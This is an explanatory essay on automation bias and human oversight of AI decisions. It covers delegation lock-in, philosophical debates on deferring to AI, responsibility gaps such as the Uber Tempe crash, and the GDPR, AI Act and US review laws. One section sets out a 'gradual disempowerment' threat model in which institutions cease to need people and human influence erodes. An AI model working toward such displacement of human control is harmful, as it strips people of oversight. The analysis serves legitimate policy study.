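Suppose Carla and Dana review insurance claims and both rely on a shared database of past decisions. If both check the AI's answers, the database stays reliable and each gets a payoff of 3. If only Dana stops checking, she finishes more claims and still benefits from Carla's checking, so she gets 4. Carla gets 0, because she looks slow and has to deal with Dana's errors. If neither checks, the errors accumulate and each gets 1. Whatever Carla does, Dana is better off not checking, and the same is true for Carla. So both stop checking and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order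 would produce it.

Hila then considers what keeps a larger group in this position. If *n* people delegate without checking, the benefit to each is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results when *n* people delegate, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is what each person gains when one more person works the same way, for example because their tools and deadlines fit together. Quality eventually falls as *n* rises, since errors spread and people get worse at noticing them. Suppose *C* is 1, *r* is 0.1, and quality falls from 9 to 6 as *n* rises from 20 to 80. The benefit to each person still rises from 11 to 14, because the gain from working the same way grows faster than quality falls. People who would rather check have to keep up with colleagues who don't, and some of them give up checking. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

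Hila describes two better outcomes. In one, a stable minority keeps checking, either because they care about understanding the work or because their colleagues expect it. In the other, institutions change people's incentives by requiring them to disclose their use of AI and record their sources, and by auditing the results.

Hila's model is theoretical and doesn't show that any real group has locked itself in. Whether an office resembles it depends largely on who bears the consequences of errors. If Dana's manager traced each mistake to her and reduced her bonus, she might do better by checking even when Carla didn't. Colleagues who work together for years can also respond in kind to each other's care or carelessness, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But this works only if they can tell who is checking, and a careful approval may look the same as a careless one.

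### Could institutions lose human influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in a similar way. Companies and governments have to take some account of people's interests because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will find it harder to make institutions serve them. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling, because each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it.

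Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people compete against teams of people and AI rather than against AI alone. If these teams outperform everyone else but produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, a growing share of important work could diverge from what people want, even though people still take part in it.

A serious objection is that people don't need to do the work to control it. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and retired people vote. Laws could preserve ownership and voting rights however much work AI did. But people can keep formal authority after they lose influence, as when a reviewer approves every decision without reading it. Shareholders and voters would still need to judge what companies and governments were doing, and they might depend on AI for that as well.

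Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's influence. A tenant could use AI to understand a planning proposal, find its flaws and argue well against it, which once required a lawyer. If such systems faithfully served their users, ordinary people might hold institutions to account better than they do now. However, the property developer would have AI too, and probably more of it. The outcome would depend on who could afford the best systems and whose interests those systems served.

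A gradual change would also give people time to notice and respond, as they have to earlier changes in technology. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but people would have to respond while they still had enough influence to succeed. The argument for that outcome is also much weaker if AI replaces people in only some kinds of work, because institutions that still need people for other work have a reason to listen to them.

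## When deference is wrong, and who answers for the result

A claims reviewer who has lost some of her skill may have good reason to follow the machine, since it now makes fewer mistakes than she does. Jovchevski and colleagues, who criticize automation bias, accept that deference can be rational when a system is much more reliable than people at something they can't check in a reasonable time. It is harder to settle what makes deference wrong in other cases and who should answer for the harm.

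### The case for deferring

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of authority, the "normal justification thesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes. On this account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would do better at what she already has reason to do by accepting the first's directives than by working things out herself. Raz thought that such directives pre-empt her own reasons, giving her both a reason to do as directed and a reason not to act on her own view of the merits.

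Raz wrote mainly about political authority, where a government's directives are reasons to act. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In her view, as Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason "replaces my other reasons" rather than just being added to them.

The main argument for this is about track records. The reviewer in the earlier example is right about 70% of claims, while the machine is right about 90% and errs independently of her. If she always adopts the machine's answer, her error rate falls from 30% to 10%. If she keeps her own answer whenever she finds it more convincing, she will do worse, because the machine is usually right when they disagree. The difference in reliability has to be substantial, though. Jäger wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority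 for someone who is right 78% of the time.

Pre-emption can also be limited in scope. A manager's instruction may override an employee's opinion about the most efficient way to work, but not her worry that the task is dangerous. Software with an excellent record on billing codes could replace a reviewer's opinion about the codes, but not her knowledge that the patient will run out of a drug tomorrow.

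The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities". This is plausible if being an authority means being better placed to provide reliable knowledge, which may not require having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Lange (2025) adds in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems do not get tired or face the social and economic pressures that can corrupt a human expert. That is true of the software, but the company that sells it or sets its thresholds has its own interests.

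In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini reject the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on an AI system, and argue that such systems can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. But an unaccountable source can still be reliable, as a thermometer is. A reviewer deciding what to believe mainly needs to know how reliable the source is on claims like the one she is reviewing, though accountability matters more once something has gone wrong.

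Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the benefit of following someone is the wrong kind of reason to give them authority. A neighbour with an excellent record of picking shares has no right to order others to sell theirs. This seems correct, and it limits what the track-record argument can establish about machines. A reviewer who ignores a reliable system doesn't wrong the system, though she may be foolish and may wrong the patient.

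### What defeats it

The track-record argument compares always following the machine with always following oneself, but a reviewer could also follow the machine in most cases and depart from it in a few. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the area by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. Jäger asks why a trainee should assume that the instructor has already considered all the trainee's reasons. With a machine, the user can sometimes check this. For example, a reviewer may know which documents the system received, and therefore whether they included the hospital letter she is holding.

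Replacing her reasons also gives her the wrong level of confidence. In the example of the 70% reviewer and the 90% machine, their shared answer is right about 95% of the time when they agree, and the machine's answer is right about 79% of the time when they disagree. If she discarded her own reasons, she would be 90% confident in both cases. She would approve the same answers either way, but she could no longer tell which claims deserve a phone call to the hospital.

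Lange therefore treats the machine's output as one weighty reason among others. He proposes that users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
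- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Philosophers call such considerations defeaters. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that the output provides, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. A reviewer who learns that the system was built without data on foreign hospitals has an undercutting defeater for its answer about one. She has less reason to trust the answer, but no new evidence about whether the claim is valid. A letter that contradicts the answer would be a rebutting defeater.

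Overruling a good machine improves accuracy only if the reviewer's reasons for doubting it are real. Suppose the machine is right on 900 of 1,000 claims. In 50 of them, the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks, and she would be right on 46 while the machine is right on 24. If she decides those 50 herself and defers on the rest, the total rises to 922. But suppose she also wrongly believes she has special evidence in another 100 claims, where she would be right on 70 and the machine on 92. If she decides those as well, the total falls back to 900. Paul Meehl saw this danger in letting clinicians overrule formulas.

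Under both Lange's rule and pre-emption, the user should defer when there is no defeater. Unlike pre-emption, Lange's rule requires her to keep thinking about the case, because otherwise she can't notice a defeater. Lange worries that defeaters are harder to notice with AI than with a human expert, since a machine doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt. That describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubts and write out its reasons, although what it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

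The user also needs to know that the machine deserves her deference. Raz's theory requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Many users of AI would struggle to meet it. An insurer may tell its reviewers that the software is 95% accurate without telling them how accurate it is for rare diseases. Lange himself thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest after rigorous clinical testing.

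### The unsure loan officer

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who followed an AI system in rating an applicant with an irregular income as high-risk. She knew that the system's data included too few people like him, so she had an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the system's rating was reliable in his case. She could be defended on the grounds that it is rational to defer to a system when you are unsure of your own judgment and have seen the system do well.

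This defence depends on how much less accurate the system is for such applicants. Suppose she is right about 60% of them and the system is right about 85% of applicants in general. If the system's accuracy falls to 55% for people with irregular incomes, she should prefer her own judgment. If it falls only to 75%, she should still follow the system. Neither knowing about the gap in the data nor lacking confidence in her own judgment is enough to tell her which to follow.

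Jovchevski and colleagues are right to criticise her, mainly because she relied on the system's general record when she had a specific reason to doubt that it applied. She could have asked how the system had performed with similar applicants, requested more bank statements, or passed the file to a colleague. They also say that her decision would be biased if it proved wrong, but this makes too much depend on luck, because she reasoned just as badly even if the applicant would in fact have defaulted.

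The defence does succeed when an unsure officer knows of no relevant gap and the system has a good record with applicants of this kind. Her uncertainty is then a good reason to follow the system. Calling that bias would imply that people should trust their own guesses over better evidence.

### Does deference damage autonomy?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias, in which a person follows a machine despite having seen the evidence against it, not only leads to wrong answers but also interferes with her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her own actions. Two of their arguments draw on procedural theories, on which an action is autonomous if the beliefs and desires behind it were formed in the right way and fit together. A third draws on substantive theories, which also consider what the person believes or how she regards herself.

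The first procedural argument is that deference can make a person's actions inconsistent with her beliefs. A radiologist sees a lung nodule with spiky edges in a patient who has smoked for years. She knows that both are warning signs and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. An AI system classifies it as benign, and she discharges the patient without follow-up because she regards the system as more authoritative. Her action conflicts with a belief she could easily bring to mind, so it isn't fully her own.

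Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this covers only people who are confident in their own assessment, and it may not cover all of them. The radiologist could believe, without contradiction, both that such signs usually mean trouble and that the system, which has analyzed the same image, is right more often than she is when they disagree. If she has changed her mind about the nodule for that reason, she is no longer acting against her beliefs.

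Their second argument is that an autonomous person can revise her beliefs. Trust in a system rests on beliefs about how often it is right, so evidence of errors should weaken it. If a radiologist's trust stays the same however many errors she sees, something other than her own reasoning is probably sustaining it. Unchanged trust after one error isn't enough to show this, and Jovchevski and colleagues don't say how many errors would be. The number must depend on the error rate she was told to expect. Ten errors in 200 cases are no reason to lose trust in a system described as right 95% of the time, but 40 errors are. She can respond to errors only if she learns of them, and many reviewers never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

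According to the substantive argument, a person who keeps deferring against the evidence has stopped seeing herself as entitled to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues blame her surroundings for much of this. People tend to regard computers as objective. In a 1998 experiment, 84 students rated advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought the same reasoning came from a human adviser. Employers add to the effect if they make staff justify themselves every time they disagree with the system but never when they agree. Staff then practise their own judgment less and come to trust it less.

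Of the three arguments, this one most convincingly describes how workplaces can wear people down, but it is weaker as a general objection to deference, because someone can defer with an accurate view of her own abilities. A family doctor who always follows the cardiologist on heart rhythms hasn't lost her self-respect. The damage comes when a person feels unable to object even though she has good reason to, and then her employer has wronged her at least as much as she has failed anyone else.

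### A duty to exercise judgment

Jovchevski and colleagues' other main argument is about what reviewers owe to the people their decisions affect. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argue that a machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life, so leaving it to decide whom to kill disrespects human dignity. The usual remedy is to involve a person, but her presence achieves nothing if she merely approves the machine's output. She has to be able to justify the decision with reasons that bear on the particular case.

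A reviewer who defers replaces those reasons with the general one that the system has been reliable in the past. Jovchevski and colleagues think this isn't enough when someone's life or basic interests are at stake and there is evidence against the output. They suggest that an error caused by this kind of deference is morally more troubling than the same error made by a machine with explicit authority to decide alone.

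The victim is equally badly off in both cases, so the best explanation is that the organisation isn't delivering what it promised. If a hospital tells patients that a doctor checks every result, and the doctor approves results she believes to be wrong, the patients have lost a protection they were counting on. A hospital that openly automated the decision would at least not be misleading them.

However, this makes the duty depend on the reviewer's role. Surgeons rely on the general reliability of blood tests without failing in a duty to their patients, because nobody has asked them to double-check the laboratory. A reviewer hired as an independent check does fail in her duty if she defers against the evidence. The argument doesn't show that every important decision needs such a reviewer.

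### Is someone owed a human decision?

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some decisions need a human being, even if a machine would reach the same conclusions. Her examples are a judge who sentences a defendant to life in prison and someone who refuses to cover a treatment that could save a patient's life. The person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for his life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. When nobody does so, the defendant or patient does not receive what Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply because they are moral agents.

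In her view, an AI system can't offer this respect. It has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, so it can't feel compassion for someone facing prison or death. It also judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few ways, whereas a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. Having to impose a harsh sentence may lead a judge to question the law that requires it, and a judge who only reads out a result has less occasion to do so.

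An obvious reply is that people may be owed the more accurate decision. Suppose doctors miss a treatable cancer in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and a machine working alone misses it in 10. Insisting on a human decision would then deprive 10 more patients of their best chance of treatment so that all 1,000 could have a doctor's judgment. Most patients would probably choose the machine. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment from human judges may prefer it. She wants the public to debate which decisions to protect, and she considers the absence of a human decision-maker a real loss even where it is worth accepting.

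Her point about statistics is weaker than the rest of her argument. She writes that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, but a patient choosing between two operations would be unwise to ignore the survival rate of each. Human judges also generalise from earlier defendants, often without noticing. A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either, since a doctor who rejects insurance claims in batches without opening the files bears nothing on the patients' behalf.

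The two sides may be closer than they look. A doctor could tell her patient, "I've looked at how well this test works for people like you, I understand what it means for you if it's wrong, and I'm going to act on it." She defers to the machine about the diagnosis, but she decides that deferring is right for this patient and stands behind that decision. Susienka objects to people who report an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it, and this doctor endorses it. This approach would give patients most of the machine's accuracy and a doctor who has thought about them. It would take more of the doctor's time than reading out a result, so hospitals that adopt AI to save time may be reluctant to pay for it.

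### When people follow a machine they don't trust

Trusting a system is different from deferring to it. Trust is an attitude, and it comes in degrees. A radiologist may trust her software a good deal and still read each image before looking at its marks. Some philosophers argue that believing someone on trust means giving up vigilance and setting aside one's own reasons. Jäger replies that a person can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance completely.

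People can also follow a machine without trusting it, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools they doubted, or a doctor who prescribes in line with NarxCare's scores because she could lose her licence if she doesn't. Such people rely on the machine but don't defer to it in the strict sense, because they don't necessarily treat its judgment as better than their own.

Such behaviour can be rational for the person concerned. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, people partly blame the tool, and her penalty is 2. If she overrules it and is mistaken, her penalty is 10. Following it has an expected penalty of 1.4 (70% of 2), and overruling it has an expected penalty of 3 (30% of 10). She protects herself by following a recommendation she believes is probably wrong, and the defendant bears the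 consequences.

Pressure partly excuses someone who follows a machine against her own correct judgment, depending on how severe the pressure is. A doctor who might lose her licence has a better excuse than one who wants to avoid filling in a form. Whoever created the pressure should bear the blame it removes from the person who gave in to it. Teaching such people to think more critically would be pointless, because they have already reached the right conclusion. Their employers or regulators would have to make overruling the machine no riskier than following it.

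### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Köhler sets out the reasoning behind this "responsibility gap". A learning machine uses data to change how it performs its task, so it doesn't follow a fixed procedure that a programmer wrote. It isn't a moral agent, so it can't be morally responsible for harm it causes. But the people involved may not have been able to control or foresee what it did, and people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. In that case nobody is responsible, although it seems someone should be.

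Adding a human reviewer appears to close the gap, since she can approve or reject each output. Organisations can then hold her responsible when something goes wrong, though she may have had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 Council of Europe study that Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warned that people in the loop could become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

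In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) summarises the findings of American accident investigators. The car's software detected the woman six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to a safety driver, who wasn't paying enough attention. The investigators also criticised the inadequate safety culture in Uber's self-driving division. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but didn't charge the company.

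Parks says that nobody in this system was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently, but this excuses the driver too much. Watching the road was her job, and she could have done it better. But Uber had given her a long, uneventful watch, a task that Bainbridge pointed out even motivated people do badly, and chose to make her attention the last safeguard. A person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault, but she bears more of the blame than her share of the control justifies.

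Engineers, managers, the driver and state regulators each contributed to the crash in Tempe, and it is hard to say how much each should answer for. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, because in Tempe several people and organisations probably did.

### Meaningful human control

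Critics of autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control", which requires more than putting a person in the loop. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among its designers and users, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

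The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but the car didn't brake by itself when one was in front of it. The bank's system would also fail the condition if it marked applicants down just for having irregular incomes, since the bank cares whether they will repay.

Tracing can fail even when many people are involved, because one person may have the knowledge and another the responsibility. Suppose the engineer who trained the bank's system knows about the gap in its data but doesn't know which applicants the bank uses it for. The loan officer signs the refusals and expects to answer for them, but nobody has told her about the gap. Neither satisfies the tracing condition alone. The bank could fix this by telling the officer about the gap, or by making someone who knows about it responsible for where the system is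 used.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An automatic brake that stops reliably for pedestrians might satisfy both, while the analysts who reportedly spent seconds on each of Lavender's targets would probably not meet the tracing condition. The conditions are therefore a better test than whether a human was in the loop. But they are vague, because people disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. An insurer and its customers, for example, may disagree sharply about what a claims system should respond to.

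Lange offers an argument for human control that doesn't depend on responsibility. Someone has to be able to notice when a system is outside its domain or lacks important evidence. This gives people who care only about accuracy a reason to keep a human involved, but only if that person finds enough real reasons to distrust the system's output to make up for the imagined ones.

### Who can still answer

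Many philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is as wide as Matthias feared. Köhler holds that people are responsible for AI in the same way they are responsible for other instruments. This view removes much of the gap, because people are responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable in a dangerous setting.

The requirement of foresight is also easier to meet than it seems. An insurer that uses a 99% accurate system on 100,000 claims can't foresee which ones the system will get wrong, but it can foresee about 1,000 errors. If it gives customers no way to appeal, it has chosen to leave those errors uncorrected. Much the same is true of control. A manager may be unable to control any single output, but she decides how cautious the system is, how long reviewers have for each claim, and whether they are penalized for disagreeing with it.

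In the loan case, several people could be at fault in different ways. The officer answers for ignoring a gap she knew about. The developer answers for the gap itself, unless it was unavoidable and the developer clearly warned the bank. If a manager allowed the officer three minutes per application and penalised refusals to follow the system, much of the officer's share passes to the manager. The shares needn't add up to a fixed total, so blaming the manager more doesn't always mean blaming the officer less.

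Some harm would still be nobody's fault. A company might test a system thoroughly and monitor it well, and the system might still fail in a way that no reasonable person could have anticipated. The same can happen with a new drug or a bridge, but it may happen more often with AI agents, which can take long sequences of steps that nobody has tested together.

Even then, victims want more than blame. Parks argues that accountability includes being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect, and considers it a further harm when nobody can explain, apologise or put things right. These duties can apply even when nobody has done wrong. For example, a bank can commit in advance to explaining each refusal, reconsidering it on request and compensating people it wrongly turned down, whether or not anyone was at fault.

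## What the law asks of the human reviewer

A bank that explains a refusal and reconsiders it on request may be doing only what the law requires. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, she must be able to give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

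Article 22 may not apply if a person takes part in the original decision, because the decision is then no longer *solely* automated. Otherwise, a person may have to review the decision afterwards. This gives a bank a reason to try to avoid the article by employing a loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the judgment was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

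A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had already found that banks almost always turn down applicants whose scores are too low. The CJEU reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one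 of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

Under the judgment, a machine's influence matters more than the formal authority of the person who signs. But a close match between scores and refusals doesn't show whether a bank's officers defer to the score or check every file and agree with it. The court didn't distinguish between the two or say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. The distinction matters a great deal to a bank that wants to know whether its officers' work takes a decision outside Article 22, though it hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know why she got a low score. The rules may also change, since the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

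In the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. An officer signing hundreds of refusals without opening a file would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what she must read, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

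The same Act made automation easier. British organisations can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore relies less than EU law on human involvement in the decision and more on human review afterwards.

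### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in describing what an overseer should be able to do. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit scoring, recruitment and education. Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight is meant to be one safeguard among several, in particular for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements.

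The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a loan office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions | She knows it has seen few applicants with irregular incomes |
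| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | She remembers that a score can discourage her from reading the file |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | She knows what risk of default a score of 40 represents |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves a loan it would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | She halts it when it starts refusing everyone from one town |

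Clause (b) mentions automation bias by name. It applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

These are abilities, and the provider only has to support them as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The list doesn't require the officer to examine each application, so someone who monitors the system from a distance could satisfy it. Only the fifth paragraph requires people to act in individual cases. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a mistaken match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

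Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months and, in many cases, tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The requirements for authority and support could be demanding, since an officer whose manager penalises every disagreement with the system arguably has neither. In practice, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

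### When these duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to enforce most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but it postponed them a few days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new timetable:

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed by their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
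| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The reason given in the regulation for the delay is that the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. The regulation also keeps a large exemption for older systems. A system already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it indefinitely without having to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

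The European Union has weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Who has to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They couldn't find out why lawmakers named only automation bias. While the Act was in preparation, the European Parliament warned that AI could lead people to trust it more than their own judgment, and referred to experiments, but the final text doesn't include this explanation.

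Their main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Its causes include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A software company can design a clear screen and write good instructions, but it can't stop a bank from giving each officer three minutes per application.

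Laux and Ruschemeier try to fill this gap by interpretation. They argue that the "necessary" training and support deployers must provide should cover automation bias, since it is important enough for the Act to name. This is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. They also worry that providers will treat clause (b) as a duty to display a warning. But Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so they argue that a provider who never finds out whether the warning works shouldn't be able to claim compliance.

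A provider could also overcorrect by designing the system to cast doubt on its own results, to show that it takes the bias seriously. Officers might then reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow this risk in order to protect human autonomy, since it mentions the error of following a machine too readily but not algorithm aversion. That would be a defensible choice, but the people harmed would include applicants whom officers wrongly refuse.

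Another gap is that a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that flags marks as inconsistent after a teacher has given them might qualify for this exemption. The teacher may still change a fair mark because the software flagged it, but the duty to make her aware of automation bias no longer applies once the provider has classified the system as low-risk.

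### Why a breach is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier see several obstacles to proving that a loan officer refused an applicant because of automation bias. The officer's awareness of the bias is a state of mind, so it is hard to verify. One bad decision can't establish a bias, and re-enacting the bank's procedure as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. An expert could examine what the bank told its officers about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. A record of 300 refusals, each signed within four seconds, would be hard to explain away. But the bank may have to keep its logs for only six months, and an applicant may not suspect anything until after that.

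It can also be unclear whether the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider considers it fair as long as women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, though picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might reasonably judge the selection fair, while a court would apply discrimination law, which in the EU has relied more on context than on statistics. If the provider, employer and court disagree about the right answer, it is hard to say that automation bias made the overseer miss it.

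Laux and Ruschemeier want the AI Act's technical standards to require companies to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, they would have each oversight arrangement tested for automation bias, but they doubt that European lawmakers will require anything so expensive. They also warn that a company can comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the machine may in effect have already made the decision that an officer signs, even if the officer is trained and well aware of automation bias.

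### Review requirements in the United States

American rules vary by state and subject. Spatola writes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are regulating government use of AI through measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review. Montana's 2025 law, for example, requires a person in an appropriate position of responsibility to review certain AI decisions and recommendations. Spatola warns that such review can become "procedural theater" if officials lack the time or incentive to question the output.

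California has a more specific law for health insurance, in force since January 2025. AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Listing what they must consider makes a breach easier to prove, because an insurer's records could show whether anyone opened the patient's file. However, the law can't ensure that a reviewer who opens the file thinks about it.

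The US military takes a different approach. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the circumstances. The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so a person need not approve each target. Much of the human judgment comes earlier, when senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, and when the armed forces test them under realistic conditions. The directive therefore doesn't depend on someone catching errors in the last few seconds, although critics can fairly object that "appropriate" is vague.

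### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on reviewers to correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly can't do reliably. Green argues that such policies are worse than useless because they make flawed systems acceptable. An agency that couldn't justify letting software decide who gets benefits can adopt the same software by adding a caseworker who may overrule it. If the software then harms people, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

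Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that the Act should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The EU's data protection supervisor has since warned in its TechDispatch (2025) against assuming that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

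The exemption for systems that supposedly don't influence human assessments illustrates Green's concern, since the presence of a human can free a system from the strictest rules. His criticism applies less well to Article 14, which adds human oversight to other requirements and requires that oversight to be effective. But the Act doesn't generally require anyone to measure, before a system goes into use, how many errors overseers catch.

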